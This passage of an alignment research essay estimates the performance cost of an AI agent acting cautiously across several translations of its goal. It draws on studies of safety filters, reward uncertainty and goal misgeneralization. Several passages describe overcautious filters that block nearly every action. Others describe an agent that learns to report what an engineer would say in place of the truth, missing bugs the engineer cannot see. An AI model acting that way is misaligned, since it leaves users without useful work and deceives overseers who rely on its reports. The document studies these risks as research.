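
The performance loss also depends on the size of the candidate set. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an agent chooses among ten arms, and an episode ends in an explosion if the reward gets too high. A filter blocks any arm that is too dangerous according to at least one plausible theory of the rewards. When the experimenters counted even improbable theories as plausible, the filter blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward, even when the permitted risk was fairly high. With a moderate number of theories, the agent performed much more like one whose filter averaged over all the theories. The paper leaves open how to limit this overcaution.

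### What carries over

The following correspondences are inferences from the model, and nobody has tested them on translated goals.

Offline agents with expert data lost little performance under heavy penalties. A cautious translator should likewise lose little when a familiar plan is acceptable under every translation and already close to the best. It should lose more when the best plan scores well under some translations and badly under others.

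A safety budget corresponds to the strictness of the acceptability test, and a test that rejects any plan with a loss under any translation has a budget of zero. In the experiments, safe agents often lost the most performance per unit of budget as the budget approached zero. If the designer let the diamond-maker risk a loss of 1 point under one translation, plan A would become acceptable. The experiments also separated the loss that a constraint makes unavoidable from the loss that a poor algorithm adds. The difference between plans B and C is the second kind of loss, so better decision rules could remove it without relaxing the test.

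The best evidence about the default comes from classifiers that hand difficult inputs to a person. Refusing an input loses little when the person answers quickly and correctly. If the diamond-maker has no plan B, but its default is now to ask an engineer whose solution is worth 5 under every translation, the average loss falls from 6.67 to 3.33.

Planners with uncertain reward functions resemble the model most closely, since their candidate rewards correspond to its translations. Inverse reward design uses the same worst-case rule. Caution sometimes improved these planners' performance, and a cautious translator could likewise outperform a neutral one if the average of the translations rewarded something useless.

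### When nobody can check the reward

Researchers running benchmarks can use the true reward to tune how cautious an agent is, as Javed and colleagues did. The designer of an agent with a translated goal has no true reward to tune against, so the agent would probably lose more performance than benchmarks show at well-tuned settings.

The designer can't calculate the loss afterwards either, because if the diamond-maker chooses B, its actions alone don't show whether the loss is 6, 7 or 0. There may not even be a single correct figure. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers cases in which people's own standards allow several ways to extend a value. It suggests that an AI might then take "a conservative mix of them all" and accept that there is nothing more to learn. In such a case, the loss is a range from 0 to 7, and no experiment could narrow it.

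When the reward is known, it can also be hard to tell why a cautious agent does well. Some offline agents performed well with wrong rewards because their training data already showed good behaviour. A cautious goal translator that stays close to familiar behaviour might benefit in the same way, even if all its translations are wrong, but only while that behaviour still works in the new situation.

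### Data that can't separate translations

More data reduces an offline agent's uncertainty, but it doesn't help an agent distinguish between goal translations that predict the same observations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares a theory about when harm occurs with a theory about when someone records harm. While the recording system works, every observation fits both equally well, so if the first theory starts out three times as probable as the second, it is still three times as probable after a million observations.

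*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training. In one example, an agent learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. The agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to say if the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different answers only on code with bugs that the engineer would miss. The paper shows that a training method that does not favor any of the agents that are equally capable in training may produce one with the second goal.

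The theorem shows that this may happen but does not estimate how often. It also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so it does not cover translation between different concepts. The need for such translation gives no reason to expect the two goals to become easier to separate.

A different kind of data can quickly distinguish between goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin in CoinRun appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of a level during training, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate the search for informative situations. Their main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in one corner. An adversary looks for mazes in which the mouse gets much less reward than it could. This leads the adversary to move the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns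 to follow it.

Ordinary training can provably miss the difference between the two goals. If they call for different behavior in only one maze in a thousand, and training stops within a thousandth of the highest possible return, the mouse may ignore the cheese in every such maze. Training against a perfect adversary prevents this in theory. Practical versions sometimes failed, but they were more reliable than ordinary training.

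This remedy needs a reliable reward in situations where the goals differ. If the diamond-maker's builders never decided whether carbon-14 counts, no such reward exists until someone asks them. Without one, the agent's caution would keep reducing its performance with every decision. Aryal and colleagues show how this can happen with a two-armed slot machine whose odds may change at any time. The first arm pays out between 30 and 70 per cent of the time and the second between 40 and 80 per cent. The worst-case agent always pulls the second arm, however well the first has paid so far. If the true rates stayed at 70 and 40 per cent, it would score an average of 30 points less over 100 pulls than if it had always pulled the first arm, and 300 less over 1,000.

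### The need for a common scale

All the rewards in a robot benchmark come in the same units, but two translations of a goal may not. Multiplying every value under one translation by five leaves its ranking of plans unchanged, yet it can change what a cautious agent does. Apply this to the third translation:

| Plan | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $5 \times U_3$ | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
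| B | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.67 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7.33 |

The worst-case rule switches from B to C, and the neutral agent switches from A to C. The acceptability test gives the same result, since multiplying by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss. The test requires only a common zero, which the default provides. Designers who don't trust their scale therefore have a reason to use this test to eliminate plans, but they still need a way to choose among those that pass.

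A percentage loss from a benchmark has no clear meaning without a common scale. The average loss of 4.33 in the original example is valid only if a point is worth the same under all three translations.

### More plans and more translations

A more capable agent can think of more plans. With the same translations, this can't lower the value that the worst-case rule guarantees, because the old plans are still available. The price can move either way, since the best plan may improve as well. Return to the original table and add one new plan:

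| New plan | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_3$ | Worst-case choice | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | B | 4.33 |
| D | 30 | 28 | −5 | B | 17 |
| E | 10 | 9 | 3 | E | 0.33 |

Plan D raises the price of conservative goal translation even though the agent earns the same as before. Plan E nearly eliminates the price because it scores highly under every translation.

The agent's chance of finding a plan like E depends on how many translations the plan must satisfy. Suppose a new plan has a one-half chance of satisfying each translation, independently of the others. With three translations and ten new plans, the chance that at least one plan satisfies them all is 74 per cent. With ten translations it is only 1 per cent, and even with a thousand plans it is only 62 per cent. The chance should be higher with real translations, since they all fit the old goal and are likely to agree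 about many plans.

Greater ability may also make the right translation harder to learn. Christiano and colleagues explain that a direct translator may have to become more complicated as the AI's model of the world grows, whereas a human simulator only has to reproduce a person's reasoning. A training method that favours simple solutions could then produce the human simulator instead. The measurements on language models don't show which effect is stronger, because those models didn't have to translate a goal.

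### How much might the translations agree?

The best reason for optimism is that a cautious agent needs only one good plan that is acceptable under every translation, even if the translations differ on other things. Christiano and colleagues expect such a plan to exist for an AI whose main task is to keep people safe while they decide what they want. If it is unclear whether people are still alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI can avoid such outcomes without settling what those words mean.

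One example is an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If it assembles one from atoms, people may disagree about whether the result is a strawberry. If it picks one from an ordinary plant, no one would doubt it. The performance loss from caution is then only the advantage of the unfamiliar method over the familiar one, which may be small. An agent can also limit its caution to decisions on which its translations of the goal differ, and can sometimes resolve those by asking a person. In CoinRun, a single answer from a person was enough to choose the right goal.

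This optimism depends on the assumption, which Christiano and colleagues state openly, that keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy, even while an AI carries out complex plans for them.

A pessimist can reply that people build more capable agents to find plans they wouldn't have found themselves. Old concepts are most likely to break down on such plans, so caution would rule out much of what makes the agent useful. On this view, the hardest CRAX tasks are the better comparison, and there even the best constrained agents lost about half the reward on average.

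Better algorithms can't remove all of this loss. A comment on *Implications of automated ontology identification* describes two settings with the same labelled examples but different right answers to a new question. A system that must never wrongly say yes has to say no in both settings, so it will be wrong in one. Asking a person for help may not work either, because they may be unable to judge the plan. In the vault example, the human simulator is dangerous because people can't tell from the camera whether the diamond is still there.

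Conservative goal translation will probably lose less performance on protective tasks with a tolerable default outcome, such as guarding a vault, than on tasks where the default outcome is bad and familiar methods don't work, such as finding a cure for a disease that doctors can't treat.

### Direction and size

The grades below are also inferences. "Direction" means the evidence is enough to predict whether the loss from conservative goal translation rises or falls, and "rough size" means it is enough to estimate the amount.

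| Question about the price | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Is it lower when all translations accept a good plan? | Offline agents with good records, and the bound on the price | Direction |
| Is it higher when the caution is stronger? | Penalty and budget experiments | Direction, with exceptions where caution prevents a serious mistake |
| Is it lower when the default is better? | Selective classifiers | Direction, and sometimes rough size |
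| Does it fall with more data? | Offline theory, CoinRun | Direction, if the data separate the translations |
| Does it fall as agents become more capable? | Language models, larger offline networks | Neither |
| What share of the possible value does caution take? | Losses from almost nothing to almost everything | Neither |

The designer can estimate the performance loss from conservative goal translation when the agent can ask a reliable person, each decision is independent of the others, and the designer knows how much asking a question reduces performance. The agent then loses at most that much each time its translations of the goal disagree, as a classifier does each time it refuses to answer.
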